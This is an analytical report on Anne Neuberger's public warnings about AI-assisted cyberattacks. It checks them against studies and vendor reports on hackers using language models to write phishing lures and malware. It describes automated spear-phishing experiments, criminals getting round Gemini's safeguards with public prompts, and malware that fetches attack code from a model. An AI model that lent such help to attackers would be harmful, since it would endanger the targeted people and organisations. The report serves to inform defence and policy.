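# Anne Neuberger's public warnings about AI-enabled cyberattacks, 2023–2024

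## Neuberger's role, her public statements and the evidence she gave

Anne Neuberger was deputy national security adviser for cyber and emerging technology in President Joe Biden's White House from January 2021 to January 2025. In 2023 and 2024 she said in interviews, press briefings and panel discussions that criminals and hostile states had started to use artificial intelligence (AI) in cyberattacks. Her warnings mostly concerned large language models, which are AI systems that learn from large amounts of text and can write prose and computer code on request. OpenAI had released ChatGPT, which runs on such a model, only in November 2022, and there was still little public evidence of what attackers were doing with these tools when Neuberger began giving her warnings.

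### Career and post

Neuberger came to the White House from the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications for the United States and helps defend its government networks. According to her biography at the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford University, she first worked in technology and operations at a large financial firm. She then entered government as a White House Fellow and spent more than a decade in senior posts at the NSA and the Pentagon. In 2013, after press disclosures about its operations, the NSA made her its first chief risk officer. She later helped run its global intelligence operations, which had a staff of 19,000, and directed its Cybersecurity Directorate, which had a staff of 4,000.

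The White House post gave her primary responsibility for national policy on cyber warfare, cybersecurity and several emerging technologies, including quantum technology and 5G networks. She was only partly responsible for AI. The president's deputy chief of staff led the work on Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, as Neuberger explained in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Countering the Ransomware Threat With Anne Neuberger*, the transcript of a public discussion that month. In an interview published as The Record's *NSC’s Neuberger on mitigating cyberattacks*, she said that the White House set policy and checked on progress, while agencies such as the FBI did the operational work against hackers. When she left on 17 January 2025, she named China, AI and software makers' liability for security flaws as the main themes of her office's four years, according to Axios' *Biden cyber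 legacy defined by AI, China and software security* (2025).

Ransomware, malware that locks or steals a victim's data so that the attacker can demand payment, shaped Neuberger's job early on. In May 2021 a ransomware attack took Colonial Pipeline, the largest US fuel pipeline, offline for six days. That October the White House launched the International Counter Ransomware Initiative, a partnership of 30 countries that later grew to 70. Neuberger gave two of her AI warnings at events about this initiative, in reply to a question from the audience or the moderator, which partly explains why they are so short.

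An official in her position reads classified reports. She can say that attackers are using AI without showing how the government knows, because the proof might expose an intercepted channel or a human source. The government can choose to declassify such information. Neuberger told the Council on Foreign Relations audience that it did so after the Colonial attack, when it gave Moscow information about a suspect in St Petersburg and asked it to act. She mentioned no comparable release about AI. She was better placed than almost anyone to know, but her listeners could not check what she said. She also had programmes to promote, and her firmest early warning came out on the day the White House announced one. This is a reason to look for confirmation elsewhere, though not to disbelieve her.

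### How an intrusion proceeds

An attacker can get into a system by deceiving a person or by using a technical flaw. Phishing means sending messages that trick people into giving up passwords or money, or into opening harmful files; spear phishing tailors the message to one person or organisation. A vulnerability is a flaw in software or its setup that an attacker could use, and an exploit is the code or method that uses it. Neuberger described both routes to The Record, saying that hackers usually get into schools through a spear-phishing email or an internet-connected system that nobody has maintained.

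Once inside, the attacker runs malware, software written to damage, spy on or take over a computer system. The malware often contacts a server the attacker controls for instructions. The attacker then tries to move from the first machine to more valuable ones. How far the attacker gets depends a good deal on the victim's defenses. Neuberger's example was a pipeline company, which should separate its office network from the network that controls the gas flow, so that a hacker who gets into an email account cannot stop the pipeline.

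The last step of an attack is to steal or disrupt, and criminals often do both. Neuberger said that criminals stole the records of Minneapolis children who had gone to school counsellors and released them on the dark web. State-backed hackers may just remain in the systems they enter. At the Munich Cyber Security Conference, Neuberger said that Chinese hackers inside American water systems and civilian airports could hardly be there to spy, since such places have very little intelligence value (Temple-Raston, 2024, *Neuberger*).

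A language model could help at several points in a cyberattack. It can write a fluent phishing message suited to its target, and related tools can imitate a voice or a face (a deepfake). It can write or alter malware code. It can also read software, or a published notice about a flaw in it, and help turn the flaw into a working exploit. Attackers did all of this before language models existed, so a warning about AI is a claim about uplift, meaning how much more an attacker can do with AI than without it.

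Rob Joyce, who had also directed cybersecurity at the NSA, described these steps in May 2024 at the RSA Conference, a large security industry meeting. According to TechTarget's *US officials optimistic on AI but warn of risks, abuse* (2024), he said attackers of all types were using AI to improve their phishing emails. They were also scanning for vulnerabilities at scale and using AI to digest technical notices, which helped them write exploits for flaws that were already public. He did not yet see AI producing "0-days", attacks on flaws that the software's maker does not know about. Neuberger's statements never distinguished as clearly between what attackers could and could not do.

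### What she said, and how firmly

Her general attitude is clearest in a June 2023 podcast interview, CyberScoop's *Deputy National Security Advisor Anne Neuberger on addressing the security threats*. A few days earlier, many leading AI researchers and executives had signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The interviewer asked twice whether she agreed. She neither endorsed nor rejected the statement, and talked instead about sorting out the most significant risks. She said she was "not generally a doomer", because it is hard to be one while being responsible for responding to national cyberattacks. But she also said that AI presented "very new and major risks", many of which nobody yet fully understood.

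In that interview, her short-term worries were the design of malware, more precise deepfakes, customised spear phishing and possibly biological weapons. She did not list the use of AI to find vulnerabilities, but she raised it two months later, on 9 August 2023, when the White House launched a contest for AI tools that find and fix software flaws. In a statement to Reuters, she said "We know malicious actors are already using AI" to speed up the search for vulnerabilities or build malicious software (Siddiqui, *White House launches AI-based contest to secure government systems from hacks*).

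Her autumn statements varied more in strength. On 18 October, she took journalists' questions from Singapore in a U.S. Department of State briefing. Asked about defences against AI-assisted attacks, she said that AI could "potentially accelerate" the development of malware and the conduct of attacks. When asked later about North Korea, she said that the United States had observed some state and criminal actors trying to use AI models to write malware and find systems to exploit. This was a weaker claim than she had made to Reuters in August. She was firm again on 3 November, during a panel at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington. The transcript, *A Discussion of the 2023 Counter Ransomware Initiative with DNSA Anne Neuberger* (2023), quotes her as saying that "we certainly see AI already being used" for malware toolkits and for identifying vulnerabilities.

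Within three months she described roughly the same activity as a fact, a possibility, an attempt and a fact again. Some of this is surely just the looseness of live speech. She used the word "accelerate" consistently from August to November, meaning that attackers could do familiar things faster. That claim is modest and plausible, but she never said how much faster, so it would be true whether attackers saved ten minutes or ten weeks.

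In 2024 her recorded remarks on the subject grew more general. Reports of her appearance in Munich that February include no remarks from her on AI; Temple-Raston (2024), in *White House's Neuberger*, covered her complaint that police operations against ransomware gangs were too infrequent. In her interview with The Record after the conference, she spoke mostly about the dangers of organisations' own use of AI, such as a water company letting an AI system adjust its chlorine levels. She added that attackers could "poison" AI models, which means tampering with the systems. Readers of her speeches need to check whether "AI risk" refers to accidents in AI-run systems or to criminals using AI tools such as chatbots.

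At Harvard Law School on 2 April 2024 (Berkman Klein Center, 2024), Neuberger called deepfakes in elections "a hard problem", according to Nakoulima, Olmos and Yoon in *Biden National Security Official Discusses AI and Cybersecurity at Harvard Law School*. That August, she said the government aimed to use AI for defence at least as fast as adversaries use it for offence (Axios, *Inside the U.S. competition to create AI security tools*, 2024).

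| Date | Occasion | What she connected with AI | How she put it |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | CyberScoop podcast | Malware, deepfakes, spear phishing, biological weapons | Concerns for the short term |
| 9 August 2023 | Statement to Reuters, in Siddiqui | Malware; finding vulnerabilities | Already happening |
| 18 October 2023 | U.S. Department of State briefing, Singapore | Malware; finding systems to exploit | Possible; attempts observed |
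| Late October 2023 | Council on Foreign Relations discussion | Offensive cyber weapons, unspecified | Scenarios she declined to describe |
| 3 November 2023 | CSIS panel | Malware toolkits; finding vulnerabilities | Already happening |
| February 2024 | Munich conference, in Temple-Raston | No remarks on AI reported | – |
| 2 April 2024 | Harvard talk, in Nakoulima and colleagues | Deepfakes in elections | A hard problem |
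| August 2024 | Remarks to Axios | Attacks in general | Adversaries' use taken for granted |

### What the warnings rested on

Neuberger's firm claims of August and November 2023, and the observed attempts she mentioned in October, are intelligence observations given without detail. She named no group, except in Singapore, where she took up the questioner's mention of North Korea, and she never identified a victim, a piece of malware or an AI product. Siddiqui noted that Canada's cybersecurity chief, Samy Khoury, had made a similar claim in July 2023, saying his agency had seen AI used for phishing emails, malicious code and disinformation. Joyce gave a similar account in 2024. These statements lend Neuberger's claims some support, but less than three independent accounts would, because Canada and the United States share intelligence closely and all three officials may have been reading some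 of the same reports.

Neuberger also gave publicly verifiable examples. On the CyberScoop podcast, she mentioned a picture from a few weeks earlier that purported to show an explosion at the Pentagon. Many people briefly believed it, until the local fire department said that nothing had happened. The picture is a fair example of disinformation, but it did not involve breaking into a computer.

At CSIS, Neuberger cited recent attacks on Prospect Health, the manufacturer Clorox and two casino companies. Prospect Health had been hit by ransomware and was still working to restore 18 hospitals across four states when she spoke. She did not say that AI had played a part in any of these attacks.

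At the Council on Foreign Relations in October 2023, Glenn Gerstell, a former NSA colleague, asked Neuberger whether AI would do more for attackers or for defenders. She answered that both views were right, and that there were "specific scenarios I won't go into here that keep me up at night", in which an adversary used AI to build particularly effective cyber weapons. She spoke more freely about using AI for defence, by detecting unusual behaviour on a network and by training models on secure code so that they can write and review it. Her reticence is understandable, since describing an attack in detail could give attackers ideas. But outsiders cannot check scenarios she did not describe, so her answer shows what worried a well-informed official without helping them estimate how likely it was.

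### The cybercrime and ransomware figures

Much of the warnings' apparent weight came from numbers, which, unlike the intelligence, can be inspected. In Singapore, Neuberger said that the worldwide cost of cybercrime would rise from $8.4 trillion in 2022 to more than $23 trillion in 2027, which implies growth of about 22 percent a year. She credited the figures to "FBI and IMF data" but named no publication or method. They may have come from a commercial forecast by the data company Statista, but the U.S. Department of State transcript does not confirm this. The 2027 figure was a projection, and it depends heavily on what the forecaster counts as a cost (stolen money, lost working days, repairs, damaged reputations). Neuberger did not say what it included.

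The following week she told the Council on Foreign Relations that ransomware alone had cost the global economy $8.7 trillion in 2022. The two statements cannot both be true, because ransomware is only one kind of cybercrime and this figure is higher than the one for all cybercrime. It would also have equaled nearly 9 percent of world economic output, which was roughly $100 trillion that year.

Her own figures from 3 November provide another check on the $8.7 trillion figure. At CSIS she said that, by government estimates, American organisations had paid $1.3 billion in ransoms between mid-2022 and mid-2023, and that 46 percent of ransomware attacks worldwide hit American targets. If payments were spread in the same way as attacks, victims worldwide paid about $2.8 billion (1.3 divided by 0.46). Whether or not they pay, victims can also lose weeks of work and have to rebuild their systems,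 but for the total to reach $8.7 trillion, every dollar of ransom would have to come with some $3,000 of other losses. The most likely explanation is that she or her staff mistakenly applied an estimate for all cybercrime to ransomware.

The $1.3 billion figure is by far the most reliable of these numbers, because it counts payments over a stated period and comes from US government estimates. Neuberger gave The Record a similar figure for 2023, more than $1 billion. The $1.3 billion estimate still probably has a wide margin of error, because the United States asked victims who paid to tell law enforcement, but many had reasons not to, and Neuberger said that data on ransoms were hard to get.

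None of these figures measures attacks that used AI. The base year of the big forecast, 2022, was almost over when ChatGPT appeared, and about five months of the ransom estimate also fall before its release. At CSIS, Neuberger reported that ransomware attacks had risen 45 percent worldwide in the first half of 2023 and total payments had risen 120 percent. When the moderator asked how the fight was going, she attributed the continued rise to ransomware's profitability and did not mention AI in that answer. She gave no figures on how many intrusions investigators had found signs of AI use in, or on whether those attacks went faster or succeeded more often than the rest. Her warnings cannot be tested with numbers without such data.

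## More convincing phishing and voice impersonation

Phishers used to have to choose between sending one clumsy message to a million people at almost no cost and spending half an hour researching one person to write a message that person would believe. TheLatter approach, called spear phishing, therefore made sense mainly against rich or important targets. A language model weakens this trade-off because it can work a few public facts about someone's job or interests into the text, and each further message costs a few cents. It also writes fluently in languages the attacker does not speak, so spelling mistakes no longer give the message away.

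Voice cloning extends this to phone calls. A cloning system uses recordings of a person to produce new speech in that person's voice. Fraudsters have long impersonated people by phone, but they could rarely sound like a particular boss or relative, and each caller could hold only one conversation at a time. Cloning lets them imitate a specific person's voice, and a language model that supplies the words could let one fraudster run several calls at once.

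### Neuberger's statements

Neuberger said little publicly about phishing. When she listed her short-term worries on CyberScoop's podcast, she said that AI could enable "more effective, more rapid cyberattacks" and more precise disinformation, but she gave no example of a phishing message written with AI. At the Council on Foreign Relations in October 2023, Gerstell, the questioner, suggested that AI would make phishing emails easy to create, but Neuberger did not address this in her answer.

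This is a little surprising, because most intruders get in by deceiving people. Microsoft's annual *Digital Defense Report* (2025) found that 35 percent of the attacks its security experts had flagged to customers over the previous year began with phishing. Another 47 percent began with ClickFix, a trick that gets people to run a harmful command themselves, and 1 percent began with software vulnerabilities.

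Neuberger was more specific about voice impersonation. In February 2024 she described a White House meeting on voice cloning and cited a recent robocall in New Hampshire that imitated President Biden's voice. The robocall was disinformation aimed at voters, and the sexual deepfakes of the singer Taylor Swift that spread online in the same period were abuse. Neither gave anyone access to a computer system, but they show that imitation had become cheap and convincing, which a fraudster could also use.

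She also mentioned FraudGPT, a chatbot that its sellers had been advertising to criminals since 2023 for writing phishing messages and malicious code. Most of what outsiders know about its abilities comes from those advertisements, which are not a reliable source. This uncertainty hardly matters for phishing, because ordinary chatbots are capable enough. NBC News' *NSA official warns of hackers using AI to perfect their English* (2024) found that both ChatGPT and Google's Bard could easily be persuaded to produce convincing phishing emails.

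In 2023, Neuberger discussed marking content as a remedy, so that people could tell authentic pictures, video and text from AI-made ones. She compared the mark to the padlock a browser shows for a secure connection, and thought the technology was mature enough to make marks somewhat difficult to remove. Marks could help a newspaper reader who doubts a picture, but they would do little for an accountant who hears an imitation of the boss's voice on the phone, because an ordinary call displays no mark and a criminal can choose a tool that adds none.

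### What other officials said in early 2024

Rob Joyce, then at the NSA, was more specific in January 2024. According to NBC News, he said that both criminals and hackers working for foreign intelligence agencies were using chatbots to sound more like native English speakers, and that they subscribed to the big-name companies' products. Neuberger seldom identified the users, tools and purpose in this way. Anyone with a chatbot could check that the purpose was realistic. Joyce did not say that more people were falling for the messages.

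Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) went further in *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, dated 24 January 2024, which estimated how much AI would help different attackers over the next two years. Its ratings, from lowest to highest, were minimal uplift, moderate uplift, uplift and significant uplift.

| Part of an attack | Highly capable states | Other capable states, firms selling to states, organised crime | Less skilled hackers-for-hire, opportunistic criminals, activists |
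|---|---|---|---|
| Researching the target | Moderate | Moderate | Uplift |
| Social engineering, phishing, passwords | Uplift | Uplift | Significant, from a low base |
| Malware and exploits | Realistic possibility of uplift | Minimal | Moderate, from a low base |
| Moving through a network | Minimal | Minimal | None |
| Stealing data | Uplift | Uplift | Uplift |

The only "significant" entry is for phishing by the least skilled attackers. This makes sense, because intelligence services already employ people who write well in English. The NCSC also expected that everyone would find it difficult to tell whether an email or password reset request was genuine, however well they understood security.

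The table contains the NCSC's judgements and no measurements. The judgements can still be tested, since a finding that AI helped experts more than novices with phishing would count against them. The NCSC also said that more numerous, complex and damaging attacks would indicate that attackers had used AI effectively. This is a weak test, because attacks can become more numerous for many other reasons.

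Its successor, the NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, appeared on 7 May 2025 without an uplift table. It said attackers were "almost certainly" already using AI to get into systems through social engineering. The NCSC still expected AI mostly to improve existing methods, but now thought the most significant development would come from finding and exploiting vulnerabilities.

### The click-rate experiment

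Neuberger had predicted faster and more effective attacks. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) tested both predictions in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* by sending emails to 101 people and counting who clicked the link. They recruited participants around universities, offering a $5 gift card, and asked for their affiliation and field. They told participants to expect targeted marketing emails, and revealed only afterwards that the emails were phishing. They randomly assigned each participant to one of four groups.

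| Group | The email | Share who clicked |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Ordinary spam, edited until email programs let it through; it mentioned a research seminar | 12% |
| Human experts | One invitation to join research projects, the same for the whole group | 54% |
| AI | A different email for each person; GPT-4o searched the web for personal details and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the text | 54% |
| AI with human checks | As above, with corrections where a researcher saw a need | 56% |

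The percentages correspond to about 3 clicks in the control group and 13 or 14 in each of the others, which is enough to show that the AI emails drew more clicks than the spam. The tie with the experts is much less certain. With about 25 people per group, a simple 95 percent margin on the difference is roughly 28 percentage points either way, so the AI emails could have done considerably better or worse than the experts' emails.

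The comparison also favored the AI, which tailored each message, while the experts wrote a single email for everyone in their group. An expert who spent half an hour on every recipient might have done better. In the AI groups, about 40 percent of those who explained their reactions said the personal touches had increased their trust, compared with about 20 percent in the expert group, but this did not lead to noticeably more clicks.

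The 54 percent figure is also not a good estimate for an ordinary office. The participants had agreed to receive emails from a study, which probably made them more likely to click. On the other hand, 41 of the 101 showed no activity after signing up and may never have seen the message.

The evidence on cost is stronger. The researchers did the background research and writing by hand for four targets, which took about 34 minutes per person. The software did the same work for about four cents. It found accurate and useful information for 88 percent of the participants and researched the wrong person in 4 percent of cases.

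Heiding and colleagues then modelled a criminal's profits. The expected income from an email is the chance of a click, times the chance that a click leads to money, times the amount. In their middle case, 2.35 percent of clicks lead to money and each paying victim loses $136. With a click rate of 54 percent, an email earns about $1.73, whether an expert or an AI wrote it. The AI system's advantage comes almost entirely from speed. In the model, the AI system sends sixty emails an hour and the expert only two, so the AI system takes in about $100 an hour and the expert about $3.50, before subtracting the value of the criminal's time.

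The researchers' headline claim that AI could make phishing up to 50 times more profitable comes from this model, not from observed crimes. They took the 2.35 percent rate from legitimate online marketing because they had no credible figure for fraud, and they left out the time it takes to turn a click into money. They estimated that the software would cost about $16,000 in labour to build. In the middle case, a criminal would need about 10,000 targets to earn that back, which is a lot for a lone amateur but very little for a service that sends millions of emails.

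So in late 2024 AI made good phishing much cheaper, but not clearly better than what a competent person could write. It also improved the messages of people who would otherwise have sent generic spam, which fits the NCSC's view that the least skilled attackers would gain most.

Defenders can use the same models to detect phishing. Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged 97 percent of 363 phishing emails and raised no false alarms, but the test included only 18 legitimate emails, too few to show how often it would wrongly flag the thousands that an office filter has to let through.

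Newer models may well be more persuasive than those of 2024, but volunteers' ratings cannot establish that. In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), one group rated three AI-written spear-phishing emails and another rated three real ones, to compare how suspicious they seemed. For ethical reasons, the researchers did not test the emails on their intended targets, so the study cannot show how many people would have clicked.

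### How the 54 percent spread

The experiment became widely known mainly through Microsoft, whose 2025 report said that AI-automated phishing emails achieved click rates of 54 percent, compared with 12 percent for "standard attempts". A note to that paragraph cites the paper by Heiding and colleagues for the claim about profits, and the click rates also match that paper. Microsoft left out the human experts' email, which also reached 54 percent. Sabin (2025), in *Axios AM Deep Dive*, then attributed the numbers to Microsoft and described the 12 percent as the rate for lures "that didn't use AI", which is wrong because the experts' email didn't use AI either.

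By spring 2026, Microsoft was presenting the numbers as an observation of real attacks. *Threat actor abuse of AI accelerates from tool to cyberattack surface* (2026) said "we are seeing" click rates of 54 percent when attackers use AI, against roughly 12 percent for more traditional campaigns. It called this a 450 percent increase, although 4.5 times as many is an increase of 350 percent. Microsoft's own monitoring is very unlikely to have produced exactly the same pair of figures as a study of 101 people around universities, so all three publications are better treated as one piece of evidence.

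### Phishing services and phone calls in 2026

The 2026 article is more useful on how criminals work. Microsoft said that people were typically still running the attacks, using AI to do research and write better lures. Its main example of industrial-scale phishing was Tycoon2FA, a subscription service that sent tens of millions of emails a month. Microsoft linked the service to nearly 100,000 compromised organisations since 2023. Tycoon2FA captured passwords and the digital tokens that keep a user logged in, so it could defeat protections that require a second proof of identity. Well-written emails were a small part of the business. Microsoft attributed the service's reach to its capture of these tokens and to a division of labour among criminals, who rented templates, servers and mailing services to one another.

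In March 2026 Microsoft, Europol and other partners seized 330 of the service's internet domains. By June the service's volume had fallen 92 percent from its average in late 2025, according to Microsoft's *Email threat landscape Q2 2026 trends and insights* (2026), and no other service had replaced it at that scale. Attackers could still use chatbots after the seizure, so the infrastructure was evidently harder to replace. Phishing as a whole declined much less, from 2.7 billion emails in April to 2.4 billion in June, and Microsoft's *Email threat landscape* (2026) recorded a sharp rise at the end of the third quarter. The NCSC's proposed sign is therefore a weak measure of AI's effect, because takedowns and single campaigns also change the totals.

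Criminals can also reach many people with older automation. On 1 June 2026, Microsoft observed an attacker send messages to more than 67,000 people at 42,000 organisations in under three hours, impersonating executives to obtain customer data or divert salaries. The attacker used a script that inserted names and addresses into prewritten messages. A language model could have varied the wording, but Microsoft explains the campaign's speed without one.

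The role of AI is clearer in Outsider Enterprise, a phishing service that the FBI dismantled in June 2026 with Google and other partners. It used AI to generate fake websites and campaigns, and investigators linked it to millions of stolen credit card records. Adam Issa, an analyst at the security firm NCC Group, said in its *News reaction* (2026) that AI was being built into the whole process, including managing campaigns, which let less skilled criminals run sophisticated attacks. Issa thought the main danger for most organisations was payment fraud and stolen logins rather than direct network intrusion. The case supports Neuberger's concern about customised phishing better than any example she gave, though it came three years later.

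The evidence on voice impersonation is weaker. Sabin reported in 2025 that cloning tools were good enough for attackers to impersonate practically anyone and talk people into handing over passwords, but gave no figures on how often this happened. Microsoft found that malicious calls on Teams, its workplace chat and calling app, had risen to nearly ten times their mid-2025 level by the end of June 2026. It counted attempted calls, and did not say that the callers used cloned voices or report how much money victims lost.

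Most attackers on Teams pretended to be technical support. Employees usually do not know what help desk staff sound like, so these attackers do not need to clone a voice. Cloning would be most useful for imitating a chief executive or a finance director, and Microsoft found that such impersonation had been largely absent from Teams attacks for several months. The growth in fraudulent Teams calls is therefore not evidence that criminals are using cloned voices more, though they may be doing so on ordinary phone lines, where Microsoft cannot observe them.

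## Writing malware faster: North Korea and criminal groups

People who write malware spend much of their time on ordinary programming, such as making the software restart when the computer does, contact the attacker's server, and search for files and send them out. A language model can draft this code, explain an error message, or rewrite a working program in another programming language. Rewriting helps attackers because antivirus software that recognises the old version may miss the new one.

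All of this saves time for someone who could already do the job. A person who cannot program gains more, because the model may give them a working tool they would not otherwise have. AI could also enable malware that behaves in new ways. Neuberger's word "accelerate" covers only the time savings. Writing malware faster also helps only attackers who are held up by writing it, so a gang that rents ready-made ransomware gains little.

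### The Singapore briefing

On 18 October 2023, Neuberger took questions from journalists across Asia during Singapore's annual cybersecurity week. Martin Koelling of the German newspaper Handelsblatt asked how active North Korea was in AI and how AI might increase the threat from the country. According to the U.S. Department of State transcript, she replied that the United States had seen some North Korean actors, along with other state and criminal ones, "try to use AI models to help accelerate writing malicious software". She said they were also trying to find systems to exploit. The rest of her answer was about defence, including the contest the White House had launched in August and training for governments in the region.

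She answered Koelling's first question in one sentence and did not really answer the other two. She did not say how many groups were involved or whether any attempt had worked. Her statement is the most careful of those she made on malware, and the easiest to defend, because even a hacker who asked a chatbot for a script and got a useless one would fit her description.

Several news reports made the warning stronger. The technology site VentureBeat wrote that North Korea was escalating its cyber capabilities by "harnessing the power" of AI. It also reported Neuberger saying that AI could dramatically augment the country's offensive capabilities, and that its hackers could more efficiently "located and target vultnerabilities" (the errors are VentureBeat's). Neither remark is in the transcript. Both would have answered Koelling's question about how AI might increase the threat, a question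 Neuberger had passed over.

Other coverage changed her statement in smaller ways. TechRadar's *North Korea has got its hands on AI*, which credited VentureBeat, dropped the word "some" from her quotation, making it refer to North Korean hackers in general. Digital Watch's *US official* said in its headline that North Korea "utilises" AI in cyber warfare, although its text said "attempting". The Korea Times' *N. Korea tries to use artificial intelligence to write malicious software* had the most accurate headline, but it misquoted her "nation-state and criminal actors" as "nation-state criminal actors", which left out independent criminals.

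VentureBeat and Digital Watch also called the briefing the first confirmation by a US official that attackers were using AI in cyber warfare, although Neuberger had told Reuters ten weeks earlier that malicious actors were already using it. TechRadar made the narrower and more plausible claim that North Korea was the first country the United States had publicly named.

### Stolen cryptocurrency and missiles

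Earlier in the briefing, Eunjung Cho of the US broadcaster VOA had asked how stolen cryptocurrency paid for North Korea's weapons. Neuberger said hacking cryptocurrency businesses, including some in Singapore, Vietnam and Hong Kong, was a major source of revenue for the regime, which used the money to advance its missile programme and launch far more missiles than before. In VOA's *White House Hopes to Lead Global Charge in ‘Promise, Peril’ of Emerging*, she explained that sanctions had left the country short of money and its hackers had moved from banks to cryptocurrency.

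US officials estimated that cyber operations provided at least half of the funding for North Korea's ballistic missile programme, according to the Council on Foreign Relations (2023). South Korea's intelligence agency estimated that the country stole $700 million in cryptocurrency in 2022, which The Korea Times reported was enough to fire 30 intercontinental missiles.

None of this depended on AI. The hackers stole nearly all of the $700 million before ChatGPT appeared. But VentureBeat presented the missile funding as "adding to the gravity" of the AI news, which could have led readers to think that AI-enabled theft was funding the missiles.

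The American response also focused mostly on money. The United States imposed sanctions on exchanges that handled stolen funds and on mixers, services that pool many people's coins to hide where they came from. It pressed other exchanges to check who their customers were. Two weeks after Singapore, Neuberger described at CSIS a new project that would use AI to spot money laundering in the blockchain, the public record of cryptocurrency transactions.

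### From "try" to "already"

At the same CSIS event, she said AI was "already being used" to speed up malware development. In a February 2024 interview, she again said malign actors were building malware faster, but she described some as only "experimenting" and said the government could release nothing more. Both descriptions can be true if some groups had got further than others. But attackers who are experimenting may not be saving any time yet, so her firmer statements needed evidence that the experiments had worked.

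Some public evidence came that same month, when Microsoft's *Staying ahead of threat actors in the age of AI* (2024) described five state-backed groups that had used language models. Microsoft already tracked the infrastructure these groups used and shared what it saw with OpenAI, which could look for misuse of its own service. The companies then disabled the accounts. This evidence is unusually direct because it shows what the hackers asked for, but it covers only groups that Microsoft already knew and models that the two companies could monitor.

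| Group | Country | Help with code | Other uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emerald Sleet | North Korea | Basic scripts, such as one to pick out certain user events on a system; troubleshooting | Finding experts on North Korea; text for phishing; reading up on known vulnerabilities |
| Crimson Sandstorm | Iran | Code for apps and remote servers; attempts at code to evade detection | Phishing emails |
| Charcoal Typhoon | China | Writing and refining scripts | Translation; research on technologies and vulnerabilities |
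| Salmon Typhoon | China | Fixing errors; the model refused requests for possibly malicious code | Questions about intelligence agencies and notable people |
| Forest Blizzard | Russia | Scripts for handling files and data | Satellite and radar technology |

The report supports Neuberger's Singapore sentence almost word for word, but only because she said "try". Its support is weakest for the North Korean part. Emerald Sleet's scripts were basic, and the only vulnerability Microsoft named among those the group researched was Follina, an already public flaw in a Microsoft support tool. The Iranian group came closer to writing malware.

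Microsoft and OpenAI had found no significant attacks using the models they monitored and no particularly novel techniques. Neuberger may have known of better examples from intelligence, but this report does not show that anyone was producing malware faster.

### Google's reports and malware that calls a model

Google took a similar view of the users of its chatbot, Gemini. Google's *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* (January 2025) covered a much larger group of attackers. TechTarget's *Google details adversarial AI activity on Gemini* reported that they came from more than 20 countries, and NK News reported that at least nine of the groups were North Korean. According to Fortune (2025), the North Korean groups had used Gemini to research malware development, South Korean nuclear power plants and foreign militaries' cyber forces. Attempts to get round Gemini's safeguards were basic and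 relied on prompts that anyone could find online.

Google found overall that attackers were "finding productivity gains but not yet developing novel capabilities", a finding that Anvilogic's *Google Unveils State-Sponsored Hackers’ AI Experiments on Gemini* (2025) quoted. Coming fifteen months after Singapore, this is good support for "accelerate" in its modest sense, but it does not show how large the gains were.

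Google (2025) reported that by November 2025 attackers had begun to use malware that changes its behaviour while it runs. Some of it used AI to generate malicious scripts or alter its own code to avoid detection. Cyberwarzone's *AI Weaponization* describes an example from early 2026, HONESTCUE, which sends requests to Gemini and receives the code for the next stage of the attack. Ordinary malware usually carries that code with it or downloads it from the attacker's server, where investigators may be able to find and study it. But an attacker who uses HONESTCUE depends on an outside company, which can close the account.

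This kind of malware is a new capability that goes beyond anything Neuberger had publicly described. It is less clear how far attackers had got with it. Google said in its report that attackers were "deploying" such malware in active operations, while Sandra Joyce, vice-president of Google Threat Intelligence, wrote that they were "experimenting with deploying" it.

### Attackers with little skill

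The strongest evidence on skill came from an August 2025 threat intelligence report by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. The report described a criminal who used Claude's coding tool to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort them. It also described someone who offered ransomware to other criminals for $400 to $1,200. Anthropic judged that this person could not have written the encryption or the parts that evade detection without Claude.

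If Anthropic was right, AI did far more for the seller than save time. The seller's requests, which Anthropic could read, are good evidence of what the seller did not know. They are weaker evidence of what would have happened without Claude, because criminals can also buy code or hire a programmer. Still, the case fits the British NCSC's January 2024 forecast that AI would help the least skilled attackers with malware more than it helped organised criminals. Neuberger had said very little about this.

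Anthropic also reported that North Koreans were using Claude to get and keep remote programming jobs at Western companies under false identities, although some apparently could not write basic code or professional English on their own. Microsoft's *Jasper Sleet* (2025) had described the same scheme in June, and said the workers had been using AI since 2024 to steal data and earn money for the North Korean government.

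Microsoft's *AI as tradecraft* (2026) describes the daily work. The workers asked chatbots for lists of names that would suit a false nationality, and had them extract the required skills from job advertisements. They used the app Faceswap to put their faces into stolen identity documents, and voice-changing software to disguise their accents in interviews. Once hired, they used ordinary prompts such as "help me respond to this email". Microsoft says it disrupted thousands of accounts connected with the scheme.

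This is probably the best documented North Korean use of AI, and it hardly involves malware. In her answer in Singapore, Neuberger mentioned only malware and finding systems to exploit.

### North Korean groups in 2026

*AI as tradecraft* also contains evidence from malware. A North Korean group that Microsoft calls Coral Sleet used AI coding tools to write, refine and rewrite parts of its programs. A sample of its OtterCookie malware contained green check marks for successful requests, red crosses for errors, and chatty comments about what the code would do "for now". These signs only suggest AI use, because human programmers sometimes write like this too. But they come from the attackers' malware, while chat records show only what somebody asked for. Microsoft found that people still chose the targets and directed the work, and that AI let them update their tools faster without expertise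 in every part of the job.

That October, Microsoft's *Tracking AI adoption in North Korean threat actor tradecraft* (2026) compared the groups. The security news site IntelFusions reported in *North Korea's hackers have woven AI into daily operations* (2026) that Microsoft had placed three of eight groups, including Coral Sleet, at the highest of four stages of adoption and none at the lowest. Another group, Onyx Sleet, had produced more than 100 files as phishing bait in August and September, with dozens appearing within minutes, according to their timestamps. These timestamps are one of the few pieces of evidence that let outsiders see the speed for themselves, although the files were bait, not malware.

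Emerald Sleet, the group whose accounts Microsoft and OpenAI had disabled in 2024, was the only one of the eight at the second-lowest stage. Other researchers track much the same hackers under the name Kimsuky. Reuters' *North Korean Hacking Group Builds AI Tools For Cyberattacks* (2026) reported that in August 2026 the South Korean security firm Genians found that Kimsuky had set up tools to run language models on its own computers. Asharq Al-Awsat's *North Korean Hacking Group Builds AI Tools for Cyberattacks, Report Says* (2026) added that the group had collected software that could help it automate attacks and analyse stolen material.

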